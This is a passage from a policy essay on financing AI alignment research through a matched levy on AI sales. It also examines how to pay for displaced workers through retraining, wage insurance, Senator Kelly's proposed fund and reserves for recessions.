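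Even independent estimates of research returns can mislead. In 2014 Terrance Hurley, Xudong Rao and Philip Pardey reviewed more than 2,000 evaluations of farm research and found a median return of 39% a year. At that rate, $1 would grow to nearly $20,000 in 30 years. The standard calculation assumes that people can reinvest early benefits at the same rate. With a more realistic assumption, the median fell to 9.8%, which would turn $1 into about $17 over the same period. Evaluators may also choose successful projects to study or give one program credit for discoveries that others paid for.

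Alignment research would be harder still to evaluate, because nobody can observe the disasters it prevents the way they can observe the larger harvest from a new wheat variety. A fund could instead track whether developers adopt the methods it pays for and whether independent teams can repeat the results.

Electricity companies used voluntary dues to fund the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which they founded in 1972 under pressure from Congress after a huge blackout in 1965. Its budget is roughly $400 million a year, less than 0.1% of what Americans spend on electricity. Senior managers from its member companies dominate its board. As evidence of its success, EPRI mostly cites savings at particular utilities, which reveal little about its average return.

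Voluntary dues to the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) worked well while utilities had local monopolies and could recover the cost from customers. As competition approached in the 1990s, utilities cut research spending by about a third in three years, according to a US government audit, and EPRI began letting members pay only for the programs they wanted. AI developers already compete, so they would have the same reason to leave shared research to others. In 2023, with help from philanthropists, they started a voluntary AI Safety Fund with just over $10 million.

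### A charge of 0.1% on AI sales

The table shows what a levy on Anthropic's and OpenAI's $131 billion of annualized sales would raise if the government matched it on Australian terms, dollar for dollar up to 0.5% of sales.

| Levy rate | Levy | Government match | Total | Multiple of Coefficient Giving's 2025 commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $66m | $66m | $131m | 0.4 |
| 0.1% | $131m | $131m | $262m | 0.7 |
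| 0.5% | $655m | $655m | $1,310m | 3.7 |
| 0.99% | $1,297m | $655m | $1,952m | 5.6 |

At 0.1%, the fund would receive about seven times as much each year as the Alignment Project awarded in its first round, but only a quarter of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. Anthropic would pay $81 million a year and OpenAI $50 million. Anthropic could easily afford this, since it had $131 billion in cash before its share sale, according to Mowshowitz.

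The table assumes that one government, or several acting together, can impose the levy on worldwide sales. If the United States charged only sales to American customers and these made up half the total, a 0.1% levy would raise $66 million before the match. A country with 2% of the sales would raise $2.6 million, which it could pay into a shared fund like the Alignment Project. Including Chinese developers would add little, because six leading Chinese AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

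The money could grow faster than anyone could spend it well. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $4 billion in July 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*. Over the next 15 months, the annual revenue from a 0.1% levy would have grown from $4 million to $81 million. The law should cap the annual growth of the fund's budget, perhaps at 30%, and put any surplus in a reserve or use it to lower the levy rate.

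### Old work under a new name

A company can collect a safety subsidy by renaming work it already does. China once offered a lower tax rate to companies whose research spending exceeded a certain share of sales. Zhao Chen and colleagues found in 2021 that about a quarter of the resulting increase in reported research was relabeled administrative spending. They detected the relabeling because administrative costs dropped suddenly at companies that had just passed the threshold.

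An AI developer's accounts might show the same pattern. Suppose its reported safety spending rises from $100 million to $150 million in the year a subsidy starts, while its product research spending falls from $900 million to $850 million and the same people work in the same teams. The subsidy has probably bought no additional safety research. The fund can avoid most of this problem by paying for specific projects with published results instead of a share of whatever a company calls safety.

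### Less from everyone else

Levy money could also replace private donations. James Andreoni and Abigail Payne found that each $100 of government grants to US charities reduced private donations by about $75, mostly because the charities did less fundraising. If the same happened to an alignment laboratory that received $10 million from the levy, its total income would rise by only about $2.5 million. The drop in donations would be visible in its accounts.

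This matters less if donors move their money to other alignment research. Coefficient Giving, Resolution's only funder so far, could use any money the levy saved it to start another organization. The fund should therefore track total spending in the field as well as each laboratory's income.

Developers could also cut their own alignment budgets. If Anthropic owed $81 million and reduced its in-house alignment research by the same amount, the levy would move the work outside the company without adding to it. The law could require developers to report their alignment spending under a fixed definition and forbid them to let it fall as a share of their research budget. This would give them another reason to relabel product work as alignment research, so auditors would need to check project lists and staff time.

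The government could also reduce its own grants. A match makes this harder because the government must contribute to collect the levy, but it could still take the money from another alignment program. Its budget would then show the match rising and other grants for the same research falling.

### Too few researchers

Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and Resolution says the shortage of experienced researchers is an obstacle to spending the money now available. Resolution may make the shortage worse. Its founders include members of the AI Security Institute's alignment team, which ran the Alignment Project, so a philanthropic grant has helped move scarce experts out of a government program.

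The Alignment Project's first round gives some idea of how much more money researchers could use. It received over 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at an average of about £450,000 each. Funding the other 41 shortlisted projects at the same average would have cost about £18 million ($25 million), less than a tenth of the $262 million a matched levy of 0.1% could provide each year. Some of those projects may not have deserved a grant.

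When funding grows faster than the number of researchers, much of it goes to higher pay. The economist Austan Goolsbee found in 1998 that government research spending raised scientists' and engineers' wages significantly, so studies that ignored the wage increases overstated the spending's effect on the amount of research by 30% to 50%. In alignment research, higher pay is still partly useful because it can attract people from product teams. Resolution pays far more than most nonprofits, though it can't match the shares that leading AI developers offer.

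The warning signs would be large unspent balances, the same researchers on several grants, and rising average pay without more researchers. Starting with a small budget and paying for doctoral students and junior posts would help. Resolution doesn't plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, so other organizations would have to train them.

Automation could also let a small field spend more. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 full-time staff in two years, so its grant comes to $2 million to $4 million per person. It intends to spend part of the money on AI systems that run experiments and do mathematics. But these systems make mistakes that can be hard to catch, and experienced researchers still have to check their work.

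### Companies that choose the questions

Levy payers may want to direct the research toward their own interests. The American Egg Board, which runs the levy on eggs, worked against a start-up that sold egg-free mayonnaise. The Department of Agriculture later concluded that some of the board's actions were inappropriate. A fund run by companies that keep their models private might similarly pay for much more research on the dangers of open-weight models than on the dangers of their own.

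Gifts of credits can also influence what researchers study. For example, Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits on the company's Tinker service for safety research on open-weight models. This research may be useful, but the credits don't help a scientist who wants to study closed models or prove theorems.

The fund should publish each grant's subject, its reviewers and any payments to levy payers or companies they own. It would have reason to investigate if a large share of grant money went to one company's cloud service, or if a long run of projects published no failures. OpenAI says its gift to the Alignment Project did not influence how the institute chose projects. A law could require that separation by letting developers suggest subjects and comment on technical feasibility but barring them from choosing grants or delaying publication.

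### General taxation and tax credits

The US government could pay for alignment research out of general taxation. The $131 million that a 0.1% levy would raise is only about 0.0025% of federal revenue, and everyone would benefit from safer AI. Developers would also have less of a claim to control research funded by taxpayers. But the money would not be earmarked, and the government could easily cancel a grant round.

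A levy with a public match splits the cost between developers and the public. Faivre and Cen point out that companies already file tax returns and governments already audit them, so collecting a levy would not require a completely new system.

Tax credits are easier to introduce because the United States and many other countries already give them for research. But they reward a company for research it chooses and can keep secret, and they encourage companies to relabel other work as qualifying research. The UK tax authority estimated that error and fraud accounted for 17.6% of the cost of its research tax reliefs in 2021–22. A nonrefundable credit also gives no immediate help to a developer that owes no tax.

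A tax credit for payments to independent research groups would be better. The United States already gives companies a 20% credit for payments to qualifying energy research consortia. If it did the same for alignment, a profitable developer that gave $100 million to a consortium would save $20 million in tax, and the results could be available to everyone. Payment would still be voluntary, though, so the developer's competitors could continue to benefit without contributing.

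## Paying for worker transition

Supporting displaced workers costs far more than testing AI models or researching alignment. A package of generous unemployment benefits, training and help finding work costs about $32,000 per person in the United States, or $32 billion for a million people. Most of the AI levies members of Congress have proposed would raise a small fraction of that. Funding also tends to run short when workers need it most. Some kinds of help work much better than others.

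### The cost of one worker and of five million

The median full-time American worker earns about $1,200 a week, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Unemployment insurance pays about $470 a week on average, for up to 26 weeks in most states. Senator Kelly wants to raise the benefit to at least 75% of wages. WorkAdvance, a US program that prepared low-wage workers for jobs in particular industries, is a fair guide to the cost of training. It cost between $5,200 and $6,700 per person in the early 2010s, or about $8,000 at today's prices. The $1,000 for job placement is an assumption.

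income support: 75% × $1,200 × 26 weeks = $23,400

training and placement: $8,000 + $1,000 = $9,000

total: $32,400 per worker

Unemployment insurance would already pay $12,220 of this, leaving about $20,200 to fund with new money. That is close to the $20,000 used in the earlier estimates for AI levies.

The table also includes a cheaper package and a more expensive one. The more expensive one follows Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a federal program that paid up to 130 weeks of income support to workers who lost their jobs to imports.

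| Package | Per worker | 100,000 workers | 1 million | 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary benefit for 26 weeks, placement | $13,200 | $1.3bn | $13bn | $66bn |
| 75% of wages for 26 weeks, training, placement | $32,400 | $3.2bn | $32bn | $162bn |
| The same, minus the benefit already due | $20,200 | $2.0bn | $20bn | $101bn |
| Ordinary benefit for 130 weeks, training, placement | $70,100 | $7.0bn | $70bn | $351bn |

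These are upper estimates, because many people find work before their benefit runs out and not everyone wants training. If claims lasted 15 weeks on average, the second package would cost $22,500. But the government also loses about $4,800 in payroll taxes alone when a worker who earned $1,200 a week is out of work for six months.

Nobody knows how many people AI will displace. Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Releases AI for America* cites a possible 12 million job transitions by 2030. Supporting every worker at $20,200 each would cost $242 billion, though many would move straight from one job to another and need no support.

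The next table compares the main proposals, using the extra $20,200 per worker.

| Proposal | Likely yield | Workers it could support |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of AI revenue, as in H.R. 10044 | up to $3.9bn a year | 193,000 a year |
| Wyden's data center tax, per percentage point | about $1.4bn a year | 69,000 a year |
| Salinas's electricity tax | $1.76bn a year | 87,000 a year, but the bill gives them nothing |
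| Kelly's fund | $30bn to start, no published yield | 1.5 million, once |
| Sanders's share fund, if dividends are 1% | $70bn a year | 3.5 million a year |

Only Sanders's plan could support a million workers every year, and he would spend much of the money on payments to all Americans. The other plans could support workers after a wave of layoffs in a few occupations, but not during mass unemployment.

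### Whether retraining works

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) is the closest American precedent, because it also helped people who lost their jobs to an economic change that benefited others. The evidence on it conflicts. In 2012, Peter Schochet, Ronald D'Amico and colleagues found that participants still earned about $3,300 less in the fourth year than similar workers who had claimed ordinary unemployment benefit. They estimated the program's net cost to society at about $54,000 per participant.

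Benjamin Hyman found a much more favorable result in 2018. Government investigators decided whether imports had caused a group of workers to lose their jobs, and some investigators approved far more petitions than others. Hyman compared workers whose petitions happened to go to lenient investigators with those whose petitions went to strict ones. Approval raised a worker's earnings by about $50,000 over ten years, even though trainees gave up about $10,000 of income while they studied. The yearly gain had disappeared by the end of those ten years.

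Hyman's comparison is more convincing, because people who chose to enter TAA may have had worse prospects than others who looked similar in the data. The 2012 study also stopped after four years, when many participants had only recently finished long courses. Still, a program that takes years to produce benefits needs long-term funding, and a skill that loses its value within ten years may lose it sooner if AI keeps improving.

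General job training has a weaker record. Between 2011 and 2013, an evaluation of federal job-training services randomly assigned more than 30,000 job seekers at 28 local agencies to three groups. One group could use only basic services such as job listings, another also got individual help from staff, and the third could get funded training as well. Individual help raised earnings over 30 months by roughly 7% to 20%, depending on the source of the earnings data. Access to funded training had no detectable further effect on earnings. The courses may still have helped, since many people without access to the funding found training elsewhere, and 30 months is a short time to judge training.

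Training aimed at particular industries does better. These programs work with employers to choose an occupation, screen applicants, teach the skills employers want, and help graduates get hired. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomized trials of four such programs in 2022 and found earnings gains ranging from a little over 10% to more than a third. Most of the gain came from better-paid jobs, not from more people working.

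These results may not carry over to a large AI fund. The programs mainly served low-wage workers and young adults, and they turned away applicants who seemed unlikely to finish. A 50-year-old claims adjuster who earned $70,000 would start from a different position. The programs also depend on employers that want to hire, so they can't expand tenfold unless the number of job openings grows as much. Per Scholas, one of the most successful, trains people for computer support work, which AI may take over. British councils planning courses can draw on the Learning and Work Institute's November 2026 review of what works in local retraining.

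Representative Casar thinks politicians rely too much on training. In the interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog, he compared training to "offering swimming lessons on the Titanic". His bill would instead pay for jobs in fields such as child care and construction. If each job cost $60,000 a year including overheads, $3.9 billion would pay for 65,000 jobs for a year. These jobs would give people work when employers were not hiring, but each would cost as much every year as training seven people once.

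In Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs* (2026), the economist Raghuram Rajan proposes a tax credit for employers that keep retraining their own staff. An employer could claim a third of the credit for each year the worker stayed employed, whether there or elsewhere. With a $3,000 credit, the employer would get $1,000 a year for three years, but would lose the rest if the worker became unemployed. A House bill that Osmonbekov describes would instead cover 30% of a company's AI training costs, up to $2,500 per employee a year, without requiring that workers stay employed. Like the UK's apprenticeship subsidies, the bill would probably pay for a good deal of training that companies would have bought anyway. Rajan's credit ties payment to continued employment, but employers might use it to train the staff most likely to keep working.

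### Topping up a lower wage

Many displaced workers find a new job but earn less in it. Wage insurance pays them part of the difference for a limited time. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) offered it to workers aged 50 and over whose new job paid less than $50,000 a year. It covered half the loss for up to two years, with a total maximum of $10,000. Someone who went from $60,000 to $44,000 would have received $8,000 in the first year and $2,000 in the second.

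Because eligibility began at 50, Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive could compare workers just above and just below that age. In a 2024 paper, they found that eligible workers were about 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years. Eligible workers also earned around $18,000 more over four years, mostly because they went back to work sooner. The program probably paid for itself through extra tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits.

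A Canadian randomized trial in the 1990s had a much smaller effect. It offered displaced workers 75% of their lost earnings for up to two years if they quickly found full-time work. The offer raised full-time employment after six months by only about 4 percentage points. Government offices may have explained the TAA benefit better, or its older claimants may have been more willing to take a lower-paid job if the benefit covered part of the lost pay.

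Even so, wage insurance looks like good value for a fund with limited money. Paying a million workers the TAA maximum would cost $10 billion, about a third of the cost of the full package. But the $50,000 limit would exclude an accountant whose pay fell from $120,000 to $80,000. A program for AI job losses would need a higher limit to cover well-paid office workers, and a higher maximum payment to make a real difference to them.

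Wage insurance, placement and training work best when employers have vacancies. In 2013 Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues reported on an experiment in France that varied the share of young job seekers in each area who received placement help. The help got some of them into stable jobs, but partly because other job seekers lost out, especially where jobs were scarce. If AI causes layoffs across many industries at once, a larger share of the money will have to go to income support.

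### Senator Kelly's AI Horizon Fund

Senator Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act, introduced on 24 September 2026, would create a trust fund for workers and pay for it with new taxes on digital advertising revenue, AI usage and the "excess profits" of AI firms. According to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026), Congress would start the fund with $30 billion, which the fund would repay over time. A council including experts from labor and higher education would oversee the fund.

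The bill would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of wages for 26 weeks. It would also support small businesses and fund a program of paid work and training that leads to jobs relying on "human judgment, trust, physical presence". Focusing on these jobs is a sensible way to reduce the risk of training people for work that AI soon takes over, though many of them, such as elder care, pay poorly.

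Kelly's office did not tell Roll Call how much the taxes would raise. The benefit increase alone would be expensive if it applied to everyone on unemployment insurance, as the report suggests. States have recently paid out about $35 billion a year in regular benefits, which replace roughly 40% of wages. Raising that to 75% would add

$35 billion × (75 ÷ 40 − 1) = about $31 billion a year

The starting money would therefore last about a year if unemployment were low, and less in a recession. People also tend to claim for longer when benefits are higher.

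The advertising tax may have the largest base of the three. US digital advertising brought in about $259 billion in 2024, according to the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade group, so each percentage point of tax would raise up to $2.6 billion. A rate of about 12% would cover the benefit increase from advertising alone. The tax doesn't depend on AI companies' profits, but it is only loosely connected to job losses, and advertisers would probably bear part of it.

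The AI usage tax has an odd base. Leahey (2026), a tax columnist, points out that it defines a unit of "computational processing" as 10 kilobytes of data. Ten kilobytes is about 2,500 tokens of English text, worth 2.5 cents at $10 per million tokens. If the tax counts the data that a model generates, the tax on a one-megabyte picture would be 100 times the tax on that text, whatever the customer paid for either. The tax on excess profits would raise nothing from a developer that was losing money.

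Repaying the $30 billion could also leave little for workers. If the three taxes together raised about $3.9 billion a year, the same as a 3% levy on AI revenue, repayment would take all of that money for almost eight years. The bill had no co-sponsors when Kelly introduced it.

### Paying for help in a slump

More people lose their jobs in a recession, and each loses more earnings. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter estimated in 2011 that American men who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of earnings over their lifetimes if unemployment was below 6% at the time, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%.

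Tax revenue falls at the same time, because most of it comes from labor. Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI* estimates that if unemployment reached 20%, as Amodei has predicted it might, revenue from employment could fall by around a fifth while demand for government services rose. Goldman Sachs researchers cited in the article expect unemployment to rise by only about half a percentage point.

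American unemployment insurance has faced this problem many times. Each state taxes employers in good years to build a trust fund for bad ones. Spending on benefits rose from about $33 billion in fiscal 2007 to roughly $160 billion in fiscal 2010, though the federal government paid for most of the emergency extensions. More than 30 states emptied their funds and borrowed from the federal government, owing about $47 billion at the peak. States borrowed again in the pandemic, this time more than $50 billion.

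One cause was that some states saved too little. The Labor Department advises states to hold enough to pay a year of benefits at the level of past recessions, but about 20 programs held less than that at the start of 2020. Another cause was a narrow tax base. California, which still owed about $20 billion in 2025, taxes employers on only the first $7,000 of each worker's annual pay, a limit that has not risen since 1983.

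A transition fund could save in advance, borrow, or charge more in a slump. Suppose it needs $4 billion in a normal year and $20 billion in each of two slump years every decade. That is $72 billion over ten years, or an average of $7.2 billion a year.

**Saving.** If the fund collects $7.2 billion every year and the slump comes in the last two years, it will have saved $25.6 billion by then, exactly enough to cover the gap. If the slump comes in years three and four, it will have saved only $6.4 billion and will be $19.2 billion short. Legislators who see a large reserve may also spend it on something else or cut the levy. The fund should not keep the reserve in AI companies' shares, which could fall in the same slump.

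**Borrowing.** The fund can borrow the missing $19.2 billion and repay it with interest from the surplus of the six good years that follow. At 4%, the interest would start at about $770 million a year. Repayment can cause problems, as it can in unemployment insurance. If a state is slow to repay its federal loan, employers there owe an extra $21 per worker, and the charge rises by another $21 every year until the debt is gone. The increase may come while employers are still reluctant to hire.

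**Raising the rate with unemployment**, as H.R. 10044 would, avoids the need for a large reserve, but the rate could become very high. With AI sales of $131 billion, the fund needs a rate of 3.1% to raise $4 billion. If sales fell by 20% in the slump, it would need 19% to raise $20 billion.

The best arrangement is probably a reserve backed by a guaranteed loan from the treasury. The rate could still rise after a slump, but slowly and only once unemployment had started to fall. Kelly's $30 billion is a loan of this kind, and it would protect the fund if the layoffs came early. It would work better if repayment began only after the fund had built up a reserve.

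### Deciding who qualifies

Helping only people who lost their jobs to AI would cost less, but it would require officials to prove the cause of each layoff. A company may introduce AI, lose a large customer and move work abroad in the same year. Some people lose their jobs because a competitor uses AI, even if their own employer doesn't. Freelancers may stop getting work, and they usually can't claim unemployment insurance. Graduates may never get the jobs that earlier graduates would have had.

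TAA had the same difficulty with imports. Some investigators were more lenient than others, which was useful to Hyman but meant that whether workers got help depended partly on who handled their case. The program stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022, when Congress let its authority lapse.

Employers have little reason to report that AI caused a layoff, especially if doing so could bring bad publicity or a tax. New York State added a question about automation to its layoff notices in March 2025, and no employer answered yes in the first few months. Osmonbekov describes two bills that would improve the records. One would require large employers to disclose AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, and the other, from two Republican and two Democratic senators, would track layoffs in which AI was "a substantial factor". Another bill, S. 4476, would let the department seek a court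 order against participating employers that knowingly misreport, according to the American Action Forum. Better records would help economists estimate AI's effect, but tying benefits to them would give workers a reason to blame AI and companies a reason to deny its role.

Helping everyone would avoid these disputes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 2.6 million people who lost jobs they had held for at least three years in 2021–23, or about 870,000 a year. Helping them at $20,200 each would cost $17.5 billion a year. If AI had displaced 100,000 of them, helping only that group would have cost $2 billion. The bureau counted 6.9 million in 2007–09, and helping them at the same price would have cost about $46 billion a year.

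The European Union's Globalisation Adjustment Fund pays part of the cost of helping workers after large layoffs. Governments used to have to show that globalization or an economic crisis had caused the layoffs, but since 2021 the fund has covered major restructuring whatever the cause, usually when at least 200 people lose their jobs. Officials no longer have to argue about causes, but the size threshold leaves out people who lose their jobs a few at a time.

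A government could help all displaced workers on the same terms and charge AI companies only for the estimated share of the cost that AI caused. If economists concluded that AI accounted for 10% of job losses, a levy on AI companies would cover 10% of the cost and general taxation would cover the rest. The estimate would be uncertain and companies would dispute it, but an error would change only how companies and taxpayers split the cost. No worker would lose support because an official misjudged whether AI caused their layoff.

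### For and against a separate levy

The simplest argument for a levy is that the companies that gain from AI should help the people who lose from it. A former White House official quoted in Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) says the industry should pay "so the cost doesn't fall on workers alone". Ramzanali cites a poll in which 69% of working-class voters supported taxing large corporations that replace workers with AI to pay for worker support. Kelly's 2025 plan would have kept the fund outside Congress's normal spending process, according to coverage collected in his *In the News*.

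But as the two-firm example showed, a levy on AI sales would collect little from an insurer that replaced its claims staff with AI and kept most of the saving. Ramzanali's list includes two charges that employers would pay, a layoff tax and a surcharge for displaced workers. Unemployment insurance already works a little like this, because most states charge higher rates to employers with a history of layoffs. A higher charge would make the insurer pay more, but it would also make employers more cautious about hiring and encourage them to use contractors.

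Another objection to a levy on AI use, reported by The AI Daily Brief, is that American customers would switch to foreign providers to avoid it. Rajan accepts that payments to foreign providers are harder to track, but thinks governments can solve this. He would start with a low rate and raise it as officials learn how companies respond.

The main argument against relying on a levy is that it would raise too little, and its revenue would depend on AI sales, not on the number of people out of work. Bloomberg Tax reports that OpenAI has suggested paying for social programs with higher taxes on capital gains or corporate income, or with new taxes on automated labor. The first two have much broader bases, which suits a risk spread across the economy. *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan, 2026) also treats the problem as one to insure against.

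An AI levy is therefore better suited to funding a defined service, such as wage insurance or industry-specific training, whose budget it can cover in most years. General taxation should fund basic income support, because people will need it whether or not AI sales are growing.

### Countries without AI companies

A country with no AI developers can tax what its residents pay for AI, but that may not help if its workers serve foreign customers. The Philippines has about 1.8 million people in call centers and other outsourced office work. If an American bank replaces a call center in Manila with an AI model it buys in California, the Philippines loses jobs, export income and wage taxes, and its tax on AI purchases collects nothing because nobody in the country bought the model.

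Suppose 100,000 of these workers lose jobs that paid $6,000 a year. Paying them 75% of their wages for six months would cost $225 million. A 3% levy would raise that much only if Filipinos bought $7.5 billion of AI a year, which is nearly 6% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined annualized revenue.

Neither Kelly's fund nor Sanders's would help these workers. Their government could build a reserve from ordinary taxes, or buy AI companies' shares as a hedge. It could also borrow from international lenders, but would have to repay them from a weaker economy. The United States lends to its own states when their unemployment funds run out, and the European Union shares some of the cost of large layoffs among its members. No comparable arrangement exists for the rest of the world. Countries where AI companies earn their money could pay part of their levies into a shared fund, but their voters would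 probably want help for workers at home first.
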